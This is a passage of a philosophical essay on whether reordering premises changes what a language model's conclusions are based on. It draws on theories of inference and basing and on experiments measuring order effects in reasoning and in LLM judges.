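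Grice's point about people also applies to models, because they learn from text that people wrote. Stories mostly tell events in the order they happened, search engines put the most promising result first, and the last question in a long exchange is usually the one that still needs an answer. The retrieval system in *Knowledge Is Not Static* relies on the first of these patterns, learning the order of events partly from the order in which documents mention them. It then gives the model a numbered chain of evidence, and it answered questions about storms and ports better than systems that treat evidence as an unordered set. The paper's formal claim is only that, for some question and some pair of reports, swapping the reports changes the probability of an answer. This leaves open which prompts are sensitive to order.

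Changing an answer when the order changes can be rational. Suppose two search results contradict each other, and in such cases the higher-ranked one is right 70 percent of the time. A reader with nothing else to go on should believe the first result. If an experimenter swaps the results without telling her, she will change her answer, and she will have had a good reason both times. If the experimenter orders the results at random, position carries no information, but the reader may not know that.

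So anyone who calls a flip in the answer a mistake has to show that reordering left the content unchanged. Grice's remark about cancelling suggests a test. If a prompt states that its parts are in random order, an effect that comes from reading information into the order should shrink, and an effect that persists needs another defence.

This defence does not work for the three-line puzzle. If the three lines entail C, they still entail C when we add any other fact, including the order in which they arrived, so the order cannot justify the answer "C cannot be proved". Order can justify changing an answer only when the evidence is inconclusive or when the order changes what the premises mean.

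Order may carry information when a model judges experiment designs. If originals usually precede altered copies in ordinary text, a judge model might have learned to favor the first version it reads. That might explain why the models Ebadian and colleagues tested often did better with the original first, but the explanation would need its own evidence. Besides, a user who asks which design is sounder presumably wants an answer based on the designs themselves.

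### What training rewards

Even when order carries no information in a particular prompt, a model may have learned to favour some positions because doing so helped in training. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, defend this explanation of why models often make poor use of the middle of a long prompt. They took the idea from research on human memory, where psychologists have argued that forgetting is adapted to the environment, since recent items in news and email are the most likely to come up again.

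To test the idea, they trained three small models from scratch (two sizes of GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2) on lists of 64 random nouns. In one task the model had to recall the whole list in any order, and in another only the last one to seven words. A third task required both.

Models trained to recall the whole list recalled nearly all of it but tended to start from the beginning, a form of primacy. Those trained to recall the last few words showed recency. When the two GPT-2 models had to do both tasks, they recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. Llama still recalled nearly everything but started from either end. The pattern recurred when the models had to fill in missing symbols in a sequence, a task closer to ordinary language-model training.

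The recency is easy to explain by what training rewarded. In the second task, the model had to recall the last word in every trial, but the seventh from last only when it had to recall seven. Primacy is harder to explain this way, because recalling a whole list requires every word equally. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other kinds of model on the first task. A recurrent network, which processes words strictly in sequence, also showed primacy, but T5, which can use the words on both sides of each list word when processing it, did not. They also disrupted the layers of the original models in which the first token attracted most of the attention. This removed the primacy and harmed recall of whole lists, but had no significant effect on recall of the last few words.

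They conclude that the weak middle is an optimal adaptation to the demands of training, given the limits of the architecture. The conclusion depends heavily on those limits, because the first word and the middle words counted equally towards success in the combined task, so the task did not reward recalling the first word better. The experiment also shows only that this mixture of demands *can* produce a weak middle, since the researchers did not measure the demands of real training text. Long prompts do not always produce a weak middle either. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, found none when Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions.

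Even if training rewarded a habit, the habit is not a reason for a particular conclusion. A doctor may have learned to always check the last page of a file first because the newest results are there. This explains why she notices a result on the last page and misses one in the middle, but the page number is not evidence for her diagnosis.

### Premises as questions and answers

The second claim can hold even if order carries no information. *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning* (Koralus and Mascarenhas, 2013) develops it in the most detail. On this theory, named after the Greek word for questioning, people treat a premise containing "or" as a question about which alternative holds, and treat the next premise as the strongest possible answer to it.

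Their later experiments used problems about a hand of cards:

1. There is an ace and a queen, or else a king and a ten.
2. There is a king.

Most people conclude that the hand contains a ten, but both premises would also be true of a hand with an ace, a queen and a king and no ten.

The theory represents what a person already has in mind as a set of alternatives, and it derives this mistake from a rule for adding a new premise to that set. First, she keeps only the alternatives that contain something found in every alternative of the new premise. If none do, she keeps them all. Then she combines the remaining alternatives with those of the new premise, dropping any combination that contradicts an established fact.

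| | Usual order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| After the first premise she reads | ace and queen; king and ten | king |
| After the second premise she reads | king and ten | king, ace and queen; king and ten |

In the usual order, "there is a king" matches only the second alternative. She discards the other, and the ten seems to follow. In the reversed order, she has no open question when she reads about the king. The premise with "or" comes second, and its two alternatives have nothing in common, so she skips the first step and combines the king with each of them. One of the results has no ten, so she doesn't infer one.

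This differs from the view that order affects only access. The reasoner takes in both premises in either order, but the order changes whether there is an open question for the premise about the king to settle. This also gives a reason to reject step 4 of the first view's argument. Someone who concludes that there is a ten does so in light of the premise about the king. That premise is her motivating reason, though a poor one, and it has that role partly because of its position.

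### Order effects in people's deductions

Mascarenhas and Koralus (2015), in *Illusory inferences*, gave four problems of this form to two groups of 120 people. Depending on the problem, people drew the invalid conclusion in 90 to 94 percent of cases with the premises in the usual order, and in 81 to 84 percent with the order reversed. Order had no significant effect on control problems for which the theory predicts no illusion. In another experiment, 977 people judged inferences such as "Some firmicute produces endospores; clostridium is a firmicute; so clostridium produces endospores". About 40 percent accepted them, and significantly fewer did when the premises were reversed.

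The theory correctly predicts the direction of these effects, but their size is hard for it to explain. If people followed the rule, nobody would infer a ten in the reversed order, yet more than four in five people drew the equivalent conclusion. Mascarenhas and Koralus tentatively suggest that those people mentally put the premises back in the usual order. That may be right, but unless we can tell independently who did so, the theory could accommodate a reduction of almost any size. In *Review of Philipp Koralus’ Reason and Inquiry* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Hoek is sympathetic to the theory's central idea but objects more generally that its definitions grow more and more elaborate as it covers more kinds of reasoning.

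Premise order can also affect whether people draw valid inferences. Girotto, Mazzocco and Tasso (1997) studied modus ponens, which goes from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", and modus tollens, which goes from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". Reversing the premises produced significantly more valid conclusions for modus tollens but made no difference to modus ponens. The researchers had predicted the improvement on the theory that people do not at first picture a case in which q is false, and that reading "not q" first makes them do so.

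The erotetic theory explains the same result differently. It treats "if p then q" as two alternatives, "p and q" and "not p". If "not q" comes first, it immediately rules out "p and q". If "not q" comes second, the reasoner needs an extra step to notice the contradiction and remove "p and q". Modus ponens doesn't need this step in either order.

However, one prediction from the theory's rule did not hold. People often commit the fallacy of inferring "p" from "if p then q" and "q". In the usual order, "q" matches only the alternative "p and q", so the theory predicts the mistake. In the reversed order, both alternatives remain, so people should make the mistake less often. Girotto and colleagues found that order did not significantly affect fallacies of this kind.

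Human reasoning about space also depends on order in some cases. *The mental model theory of spatial reasoning re-examined* found that a problem whose premises allow two arrangements is easier when the premise that creates the ambiguity comes last. These studies are less relevant to the puzzle about the three lines, which requires only modus ponens. Reversing the premises of a single modus ponens did not affect people, so a model that fails on the reversed lines is not obviously making a human mistake.

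### Reversing the premises for 38 models

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* applied the erotetic theory to language models. The researchers used software that implements a later version of the theory to generate 383 problems on which that version predicts a fallacy. They set the problems in invented situations, such as an alchemist studying substances, and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5-preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest date from the first half of 2025. A response counted as a fallacy if it was logically wrong and matched the theory's prediction.

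Reversing the premises reduced GPT-4.5-preview's fallacies by 68 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 50 percent. Across all 38 models, the reduction ranged from 20 to 88 percent and was statistically significant for 27. The reported test statistics are consistent with a fall from about 25 fallacies to 8 for GPT-4.5-preview and from about 88 to 44 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the percentages are based on very few cases. The reduction for o1-mini was also 50 percent, but its test statistics are consistent with a fall from two fallacies to one.

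Chance may account for part of the reduction. If a model commits each fallacy half the time, at random, then about half of its errors will disappear when the same prompts are run again. Rerunning the problems in their original order would measure this effect, but the study reports no such rerun. Counting new fallacies as well as removed ones would also help, because random errors should appear about as often as they disappear. The study, however, defines a blocked fallacy as one where the answer becomes correct after reversal, so new errors do not count against the reversal. The significance tests do not solve the problem if they compare the original fallacies only with those that remained.

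It is also unclear whether the study changed only the order. In its illustration, the small model Gemma 2 9B commits a fallacy on a problem about psychic abilities and avoids it when the premises are reversed, but the reversed problem is about engineered organisms. If other problems also changed subject when reversed, the figures combine the effects of order and wording. The illustration also lists the same predicted fallacy for both orders, so Gemma's better answer counts as a fallacy blocked by reversal, even though the theory did not predict that reversal would block it.

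The study's other main finding is that a larger share of the errors made by models that users rated more highly in head-to-head comparisons were fallacies that the theory predicts (rank correlation 0.36). These models did not answer more of the problems correctly. This is some evidence that the errors of stronger models resembled human errors, but the researchers draw no conclusion about mechanism. They note that the models may have learned fallacious reasoning from human-written text. A model could reproduce the typical human answer to such a problem without treating any premise as a question.

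### Explaining an order effect and justifying it

Even if the erotetic theory is true of both people and models, a critic can object that it explains order effects without justifying them. Understanding why people infer a ten does not make the inference valid, just as understanding why a straight stick looks bent in water does not make the stick bent.

Defenders can reply that the theory also describes how a reasoner can correct the error through the same kind of reasoning. Suppose that before reading the second premise, she asks herself whether there is a king. The alternative with the ace and queen then splits into one with a king and one without. When she reads that there is a king, she discards only the one without, and is left with "king, ace and queen" and "king and ten". She reaches the same alternatives when the premises are reversed, so asking the question removes both the fallacy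 and the order effect. Koralus and Mascarenhas prove that a reasoner who asks such a question about every basic statement in a premise, just before adding the premise, will draw only valid conclusions.

Asking every question, though, can produce more alternatives than people can keep in mind. Four independent yes-or-no questions can produce 16, and Koralus and Mascarenhas put the limit at about five to seven. It therefore makes sense to skip most questions and ask more when something seems wrong. Hoek describes the fallacies the theory predicts as by-products of steps that normally make reasoning accurate and efficient. Hoek adds that a friend can show you your mistake just by raising the right question.

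This reply justifies a method of reasoning but not the conclusion that there is a ten. That is enough for the question about reasons, because a person can base a belief on a premise that supports it poorly. But the reply applies only to order effects that the method would produce, and only where asking the right questions would correct the resulting errors.

The reply suggests an experiment on models. After a model has inferred the ten, we could ask whether the hand might contain an ace, a queen and a king but no ten. A model that reasons as the theory describes should give up the conclusion and then give the same answer in both orders. Some models back down whenever a user challenges them, so the experiment would also need similar questions about valid conclusions, which the model should keep. The theory makes no such prediction for many other order effects. For instance, it does not explain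 why Qwen could solve arithmetic problems at the end of a long prompt but not in the middle.

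## The view that the causal route decides, and the tests it needs

The program that answers with the last capital letter stops answering C if we delete "if B then C" from the end of the three lines, even though it used that line only as a source of letters. So a conclusion can depend on a premise that was not a reason for it. The program that reads once and keeps a list needs a favourable order, but in that order it derives C from the premises, so a premise can be a reason even when its position made a difference. On the fourth view, whether a premise is a reason depends on how it produced the conclusion.

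The philosopher John Turri, in *Believing For a Reason* (2011), argues for a causal view of this kind with the example of Butch, a butcher who can judge the weight of meat by eye as reliably as a scale. Butch looks at a slab on a scale and has two good reasons to believe it weighs 25 pounds, the scale's reading and his own impression. He forms the belief for only one of them. Something must explain why he believes it for that reason and not the other, and Turri's answer is that only that reason caused the belief.

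However, Davidson's climber example shows that causation alone is not enough to make something a person's reason. Requiring a short causal route does not help either. Turri imagines that a random fault in Wilt's brain makes his belief that the lettuce has wilted directly cause a belief that the Patriots will win twelve games. The lettuce is not his reason for that belief. Long routes can also be good ones. *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* gives the example of someone who infers "p and q" from "p and q and r", and then infers "p". Her belief in "p" rests indirectly on "p and q and r". Defenders of the fourth view therefore have to explain what makes a route the right one.

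### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?* (2012), Boghossian discusses a person who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, and concludes that the streets are wet. According to his taking condition, she has inferred this only if she takes her premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he contrasts inference with the habit of a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The second thought depends on the content of the first, but the depressive doesn't treat his fun as evidence of suffering.

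The example matters for language models because they learn which sentences tend to follow which. To meet the taking condition, a model would need a state that represents the three lines as supporting C and helps produce the answer. The state could be tacit. Boghossian compares it to the rules for operating a phone, which guide people long after they have stopped thinking about them.

Adding "these lines support C" to the prompt would not be enough, because that line would be a fourth premise and the model would still have to draw the conclusion from all four. Boghossian faces the same regress for people, and replies that a general state can control behaviour without a further inference, as when a tennis player intends to use her backhand for any ball that comes to her left.

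Experimenters can look for such a state by asking the model, in each order, whether the lines support C. If the answer is yes both times but the model concludes C in only one order, its judgement of support is not enough to produce the conclusion. If the judgement and the conclusion always agree, they may have a common cause, so experimenters would also have to change the judgement and see whether the conclusion changes with it.

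Boghossian himself excludes machines, because he is interested in inference for which we can hold the thinker responsible, and he thinks we hold at most a machine's designers, builders or users responsible for its reasoning. The puzzle about the three lines concerns only what the conclusion was based on, so we could set responsibility aside. But Boghossian would object, because he thinks basing also requires a mental action guided by an aim.

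Other philosophers reject the condition even for people. Wright (2012) concludes that we should drop it, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge that people gain by inference. If they are right, a model could base C on the premises without any such state.

### Manifesting a cognitive trait

Turri's own account starts from two accidents. A baby knocks over a glass and it breaks, and a carafe falls but someone catches it because glass is fragile. Fragility helps to explain both outcomes, but only the breaking *manifests* fragility. Turri argues that a reason likewise causes a belief in the right way when its causing the belief manifests one of the person's cognitive traits, meaning her habits of forming beliefs in certain circumstances. People have habits of trusting what others tell them and reasoning by modus ponens,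 but nobody has a habit of inferring football results from lettuce.

This account is easier to apply to models, because Turri suggests extending it to systems in general. Suppose a coffee machine malfunctions and starts a fire, and the fire happens to boil the water and produce a perfect pot of coffee. The machine gets no credit for the coffee, because the result does not manifest the features that let the machine make coffee in a normal environment. Similarly, a model would need a stable tendency to move from premises of a certain kind to the conclusions they support, and its move from "A is true" to C would have to manifest that tendency.

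It is not enough for some step between the premise and the conclusion to manifest good habits of reasoning. For example, the words "A is true" might remind a model of a familiar puzzle whose answer is also C, and the model might then reason flawlessly from the remembered puzzle. The later steps would manifest good habits of reasoning, but the model would not have based C on the line in the prompt.

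The last-letter program raises a difficulty for the account, because answering with the last letter is also a stable habit. A defender can reply that this habit responds to the letter and not to what the rule means, so the program's reason, if it has one, is that C comes last. The reply is plausible, but then we cannot apply the account until we know which feature of a premise the model responds to. Turri also leaves "manifest" undefined and relies on us to recognize clear cases. He appeals to a normal environment as well, and it is unclear whether a prompt of 64,000 tokens or a shuffled list of rules is a normal environment for a language model.

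### Dispositions and interference

Wedgwood, in *Doxastic Rationality*, describes a disposition as a function from stimuli to responses that holds in every normal case, meaning every case in which nothing interferes. Someone with the modus ponens disposition accepts an argument of that form as a result of considering it. If we apply this to models, an unfavourable position might interfere with the disposition without removing it.

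Wedgwood explains when someone holds a belief *rationally*, which requires more than having a reason for it. He borrows from Turri the case of a thinker who believes "p" and "if p, then q" and infers "q", but only because she is disposed to infer anything from any two premises. She plausibly bases her belief on those premises, yet she does not hold it rationally. So a model that reached C by such a rule might have had the premises as its reasons and still have reasoned terribly.

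Wedgwood also measures how rational a disposition is by the average rationality of its results over a range of cases. In his example, one disposition always produces attitudes that are 80 percent rational. Another is equally likely to produce attitudes that are 90 or 60 percent rational, so its average is 75. If the 90 and the 60 came from two orders of the same premises, the first disposition would be better over both orders, but the second would be better if we counted only the favourable order. Whether a model's disposition is good enough can therefore depend on which orders we include.

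The philosopher John Hyman treats desires as dispositions and deviant causes as their side effects. Schroeder (2019), in *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions*, quotes Hyman's example of a driver who takes a drug that makes people sleepy, becomes drowsy, crashes and is knocked unconscious. The drug caused the loss of consciousness, but not by putting the driver to sleep.

Schroeder objects that Hyman's account covers desires but not beliefs, and that people usually cannot tell which route their own motives took. In his example, he buys a bicycle wanting to go on weekend tours, support the local shop and look sporty to his neighbours. He can honestly name the tours as his reason without knowing whether that wish caused the purchase in the right way. The first objection limits how much the account can help here, since the puzzle concerns a conclusion. The second is less serious for models,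 because experimenters can run the same model thousands of times with one line changed and can also alter its internal states.

Boghossian has a more basic worry, that a disposition to move from some thoughts to others looks like mere causation. Broome (2012) answers that it depends on how the disposition works, since many dispositions work through mental activity. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose that an inference follows a rule built into the thinker's mental architecture, which applies to the form of the premises whatever their content. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, explain that on this proposal a mind can have a rule and still break it often because of performance errors. That would allow for order effects, but it also means that frequent failures could not show that a model lacks the rule.

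Gottlieb and colleagues think that if language models think at all, they only associate. On their account, an association differs from an inference in that only non-rational interventions can change it. If a model withdraws C when we change "A is true" to "A is false", it may be responding to evidence, or the new wording may have triggered a different association, so the result would not settle the dispute.

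### Changing the premise and the order

Research on whether a model's written reasoning matches the process behind its answer has mostly looked at patterns of input and output, according to the abstract of an ICML talk, *“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*. Such patterns cannot identify a causal route, but they can rule many out. The most useful experiment changes the content of a premise within each order and, separately, changes the order while keeping the content fixed. The three programs illustrate this.

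| Prompt | Last-letter program | List, one reading | List, repeated readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | C | C | C |
| Original order without "A is true" | C | C not proved | C not proved |
| Original order with "if B then not C" | C | not C | not C |
| Reversed order | A | C not proved | C |
| Reversed order without "A is true" | B | C not proved | C not proved |

Deleting "if B then C" would not distinguish the programs, because all three would stop answering C. Deleting "A is true" exposes the last-letter program, and so does changing the last rule to "if B then not C". It therefore helps to test every premise, and to negate premises as well as delete them. Deletion also moves the remaining lines, which is a problem when studying position. Replacing "A is true" with an irrelevant line such as "D is true" keeps them in place.

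Negating premise A does not make C false, so the correct answer becomes "C cannot be proved". A model that answers "C is false" commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which is common in people. Turri counts even that habit as a cognitive trait, so the premise could still be the model's reason, though a bad one.

For a model that concludes C in at least one order, there are four possible results:

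| | Changing the premise changes the answer in at least one order | Changing the premise never changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Reordering leaves the answer the same** | The premise made a difference, and its position may not have mattered | The model ignored the premise, or had another way to reach the answer |
| **Reordering changes the answer** | The premise made a difference, and so did position | Something else in the prompt, or position itself, probably produced the answer |

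The top left result is the strongest support for calling the premise a reason, but it does not prove that the premise is one. A program that had memorized this exact prompt in both orders could answer C to it and "C cannot be proved" to everything else. Replacing A, B and C with new words would detect such a program.

Another check is to reword a premise without changing what follows from it. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use laws of logic to do this, for instance turning "all birds can fly" into "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". In one of their examples, a model correctly answered that a conclusion was unknown, then answered "no" after they replaced one premise with an equivalent one. They point out that the first answer may have been a guess or a response to surface patterns. A model that follows the logic should change its answer when a premise's meaning changes, but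 not when only its wording does.

The bottom left result includes cases where a premise matters in only one order, as "A is true" does for the program that reads once. In the original order, the program no longer reaches C if that premise is deleted. In the reversed order, it never reaches C, with or without the premise. Averaging the two results and calling the premise half a reason would be a mistake, because the program derived C from "A is true" in the original order and drew no conclusion in the reversed order for which the premise could have been a reason. But a model could produce the same pattern through a shortcut that works only when "A is true" comes first, so the pattern alone does not show that the route was a good one.

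A model can also give the same answer in both orders while relying on a premise in only one of them. Suppose a model derives C from the premises when "A is true" comes first, but guesses C when "if B then C" comes first because C is the first conclusion mentioned. An experiment that only shuffled the premises would find no order effect. Deleting "A is true" from each order would reveal that the model needed it only when it came first.

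### How a backup cause can hide a reason

A removal test can also miss a reason. Turri describes a baseball game in which Curt Schilling pitches brilliantly and the Red Sox win. Removing Schilling would not have changed the result, because Pedro Martinez would have pitched instead and also won. Yet Schilling helped to win the game and Martinez did not. Turri uses the example to argue that something that merely *would* have caused a belief is not a reason for it.

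We can build a backup into the logic puzzle by adding "D is true" and "if D then A". A model can then still reach C if we delete either "A is true" or "D is true". C loses its support only if we delete both. The number of tests grows quickly with the number of premises. Ten premises give 1,024 combinations of lines to keep or delete, and we would need to test each combination in every order of interest. A backup can also lie outside the prompt, because a model may have learned a well-known fact in training and still use it after we delete the premise that states it. Avoiding this problem is one advantage of the invented words that Chen and colleagues used.

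Even deleting premises in every combination does not show which one the system used to reach its answer. If "A is true" and the two rules leading to C come before the lines about D, the program that rereads the lines derives C from A before it reads about D. If the lines about D come first and "A is true" comes last, it derives C from D, and "A is true" adds nothing. The program's answer is the same in both orders, and so is the result of every deletion. Reordering can therefore change a system's reasons without changing its answers, and only a record of the intermediate steps would reveal the change.

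Sometimes two causes both operate, and either would have been enough on its own. Turri allows for such cases but says he has no clear intuition about whether each cause then makes a difference. Wedgwood is inclined to say that a person holds a belief rationally if a rational and an irrational disposition are each sufficient for it, but not if the belief needed both. On this view, a judge model's verdict could still be rational despite a preference for the first option, provided the model's assessment of the options was enough alone to produce that verdict.

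### How averages hide flips

Experiments on models usually cover many items, and the choice of measure can hide exactly what the two-way test looks for. Suppose a judge model compares 100 pairs of answers and is right about 80 of them in each order. Let b be the number it gets right in both orders. It is then right in only the first order for 80 − b pairs, and in only the second for another 80 − b, so

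flips = 2 × (80 − b).

The value of b is at most 80. It is at least 60 because the judge makes 20 errors in each order, so it gets at most 40 pairs wrong in at least one order.

| Right in both orders | Right in the first order only | Right in the second order only | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Accuracy is 80 percent in each order in every row, while the number of flips ranges from 0 to 40.

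Both-orders accuracy distinguishes the rows. A judge that always picks the answer in the same position is right in half of its single presentations but never in both orders, so it scores zero. However, the measure doesn't distinguish a pair that the judge gets wrong in both orders from one where changing the order changes its choice. When there are more than two possible answers, a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another, so experimenters should compare the answers themselves as well as whether they are right.

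### How many flips are due to chance

A judge can flip without any position bias. Suppose it picks the better answer with probability 0.8 on every pair, at random and regardless of order. The chance that it is right once and wrong once is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

A model that picks correctly 80 percent of the time, with independent errors in each order, will flip on about 32 percent of pairs and be right in both orders on 64 percent. Opus 4.6 came close to this pattern of independent errors in Ebadian and colleagues' study. Its accuracy was about 66 percent, so independent errors would make it right in both orders on about 44 percent of pairs, and the measured figure was 43 percent. Its number of flips alone is therefore not evidence of position bias.

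Accuracy alone does not tell us how many flips to expect from chance. A judge that always gets the same 80 pairs right and the same 20 wrong also has an accuracy of 80 percent, but it never flips. The baseline has to come from running the same prompts again in the same order. If the judge is right about a given pair with probability p1 in one order and p2 in the other, and the runs are independent, then

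disagreement after a swap = p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1),

disagreement on a rerun, averaged over the two orders = p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2).

The difference between the two flip rates is (p1 − p2)². With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the judge's verdict changes 34 percent of the time after a swap and 30 percent of the time on a rerun. A sizeable position effect of 20 percentage points adds only 4 points to the flip rate. Comparing flip rates can easily miss such an effect, so it is better to run each item many times in each order and estimate the two probabilities directly.

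Published measures often mix the two sources of inconsistency. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) count how often a judge fails to reverse its verdict when two answers swap places. They acknowledge that randomness contributes to the count, but describe the rates they found for three models, from 25 to 76 percent, as positional bias. They also repeated their evaluation ten times for two Qwen models and found that the overall rate barely changed. This is weaker evidence of stable verdicts than it seems, because over their 9,750 pairs the overall rate of the random judge described above would also vary by only about half a percentage point. However, the rate for Qwen3-4B varied by about 0.15 points, less than the random judge's would, which suggests that its behaviour on most individual pairs did repeat.

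Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 50 times on each of 29 comparisons. "Flip rate" there means the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 20 percent, two runs chosen at random will disagree 32 percent of the time, so the figure is not comparable with a flip rate from swapping the answers. Yagubyan also randomized the order of the answers between runs, so the results are not a pure rerun baseline. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it, so experiments at that setting also need reruns. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to have a 95 percent chance of matching the majority verdict of all 50.

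Repeated runs also make the two-way test more informative. Suppose a model concludes C in 95 percent of runs when "A is true" comes first and in 55 percent when it comes last, and replacing that line with an irrelevant one lowers both figures to 10 percent. The premise then raises the probability of C by 85 percentage points when it comes first and by 45 when it comes last. A single run of each prompt could easily have suggested that the premise mattered equally in both orders, or in only one. Turri leaves open whether a belief can be based on a reason to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how much the reason helped cause it. If it can, these figures would be some evidence that the model's conclusion was based on the premise in both orders, but to a lesser degree when the premise came last.

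## Does a shuffled premise go unused or get misused?

Reordering the premises can make a model fail in at least three ways. The model may leave out a premise (omission), assert a rule or fact that it was not given and did not derive (invention), or use a premise at the wrong step (misplacement). Final answers alone don't show which failure occurred, so the most useful evidence comes from tasks in which the model writes out its steps.

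### Proofs from shuffled rules

Chen and colleagues' logic puzzles are a task of this kind. Each puzzle listed some facts about Alice, some rules with one to three conditions ("If feg and tess, then rabe") and a conclusion to prove. The proofs needed only modus ponens. The model had to say at each step whether it was using a fact or a rule, and a response counted as correct only if the whole proof was valid. There were 200 puzzles for each proof length from 4 to 12 rules. Each puzzle came in five orders, and each order came with 0, 5 and 10 irrelevant rules mixed in, for a total of 27,000 prompts.

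To measure how far an order departs from the proof, the researchers used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of rules:

τ = (pairs in proof order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Twelve rules form 66 pairs. If every pair is in proof order, τ is 1, and if the list is reversed, τ is −1. At τ = 0.5, about 50 of the 66 pairs are still in proof order.

The results are historical, since the models date from 2023. With four rules, order hardly affected GPT-4-turbo, which proved 99.0 percent of conclusions when the rules were in proof order and 98.8 percent when they were shuffled. With 12 rules, it proved 96.5 percent in proof order and between 76.0 and 84.5 percent in the other orders. PaLM 2-L fell from 88.0 percent in proof order to 57.5 percent in reverse. GPT-4-turbo did worst at τ = 0.5, the mildest reordering, and better when the rules were fully reversed, but PaLM 2-L did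 not benefit from full reversal. Chen and colleagues point out that a reversed list suits a reasoner who works back from the conclusion to the facts.

A control experiment separates the order of the rules from their place in the prompt. Chen and colleagues gave PaLM 2-L the 12 relevant rules as a block at the beginning, middle or end of a list that also held 10 irrelevant ones. The model scored 36.5, 36.5 and 35.0 percent with the relevant rules in proof order, and 16.0, 18.5 and 19.5 percent with them shuffled. Moving the block made little difference, while shuffling the rules within it roughly halved the score. The prompts were no longer than about 300 tokens, so the model was not losing rules in the middle of a long text.

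### Facts the model had not proved

Chen and colleagues sorted the failures by what the model wrote. These are the results for 12 rules with no irrelevant ones, in percent of responses:

| Model and order | Valid proof | "Cannot be proved" | Invented rule | Invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, proof order | 96.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo, τ = 0.5 | 76.0 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 11.5 |
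| GPT-4-turbo, reversed | 84.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| PaLM 2-L, proof order | 88.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| PaLM 2-L, τ = 0.5 | 74.5 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| PaLM 2-L, reversed | 57.5 | 1.0 | 11.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, proof order | 30.0 | 24.5 | 9.5 | 35.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, τ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 54.5 | 9.5 | 33.0 |

GPT-3.5-turbo often answered that the conclusion could not be proved, as in the puzzle about the three lines, but the two stronger models usually did not. When GPT-4-turbo got the rules in reverse order, it never gave that answer, and all its failures contained an invented rule or fact.

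Chen and colleagues attribute this to a habit of using the rules in the order they appear. If the next rule doesn't apply yet, the model may assert the missing condition and carry on. Suppose the premises are given in the order "if B then C", "if A then B", "A is true". A model with this habit might write "B is true, so C is true". C is still the right answer, but the written argument for it no longer uses "A is true".

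The strict scoring matters because scoring only the conclusion could have hidden GPT-4-turbo's order effect. If every proof with an invented step still ended in the right conclusion, the model would have scored 99.5 percent in proof order and 100 percent in reverse by that measure.

"Invented" may overstate the error, though. In the puzzles without irrelevant rules, the proof uses every rule, so the conditions of every rule follow from the premises. A model that asserts B just to apply "if B then C" has therefore asserted something true, but too early. It may have worked out B from "A is true" without writing the step down, in which case it used the premise and only mislabeled B as a given fact. Or it may have assumed B because a rule required it. The written proof looks the same in both cases, and the error table counts them together.

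### Thomas's lost bills

Word problems show misplacement more clearly. All four models solved the problem about Thomas in its original order, and all four failed when the sentence "He lost 10 bills while getting home" was moved to just before the question. In the correct calculation, Thomas has 50 twenty-dollar bills, then 40 after losing 10 and 20 after spending 20. Those 20 bills are worth 400 dollars, which triples to 1,200 dollars, or 240 five-dollar bills.

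In the response Chen and colleagues print for the reordered problem, the model halves 50 bills to 25, triples 500 dollars to 1,500 and changes the money into 300 fives. It reaches the sentence about the loss only after these steps, and subtracts 10 to get 290.

Was the loss a reason for that answer? Let n be the number of bills that Thomas lost. The two calculations then give

right answer = (50 − n) × ½ × 20 × 3 ÷ 5 = 300 − 6n,

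misplaced answer = 300 − n.

If we changed the sentence to say that Thomas lost 20 bills, the right answer would be 180. A model that misplaces the loss would answer 280, and one that ignores it would answer 300. The premise affects both of the first two answers, but each lost bill removes six fives in the correct calculation and only one in the other. Deleting the sentence would change the answer in both orders, so a test that did only that might wrongly suggest that the premise had the same role in both.

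It seems fair to call the loss the model's reason for subtracting ten from something, but it is harder to call it the reason for answering 290. That answer depends on ten five-dollar bills going missing at the end, but in the prompt, ten twenties went missing before Thomas got home. On this reading, the model used the sentence about the loss but based its answer on a consideration that the sentence does not express.

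In the printed response, the model's last step repeats the sentence about the loss, including "while getting home", and then subtracts ten from 300. The words that show when the loss happened were therefore available at the step where they mattered, though the model may have copied them without taking account of them. The prompt held another clue, since Thomas spends half of the "remaining" bills before the text has mentioned any loss.

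In another response, GPT-4-turbo first misread a premise and then left it out. The problem describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars. There are 12 red cars, two fewer green cars than red, and three times as many blue cars as green. The rest are yellow, so the right answer is 23 yellow cars. When the sentence introducing the yellow cars was moved ahead of the one about the blue cars, the model took the multiplication to be about yellow cars. It then wrote that the relationship seemed to be misstated, dropped it and answered 53.

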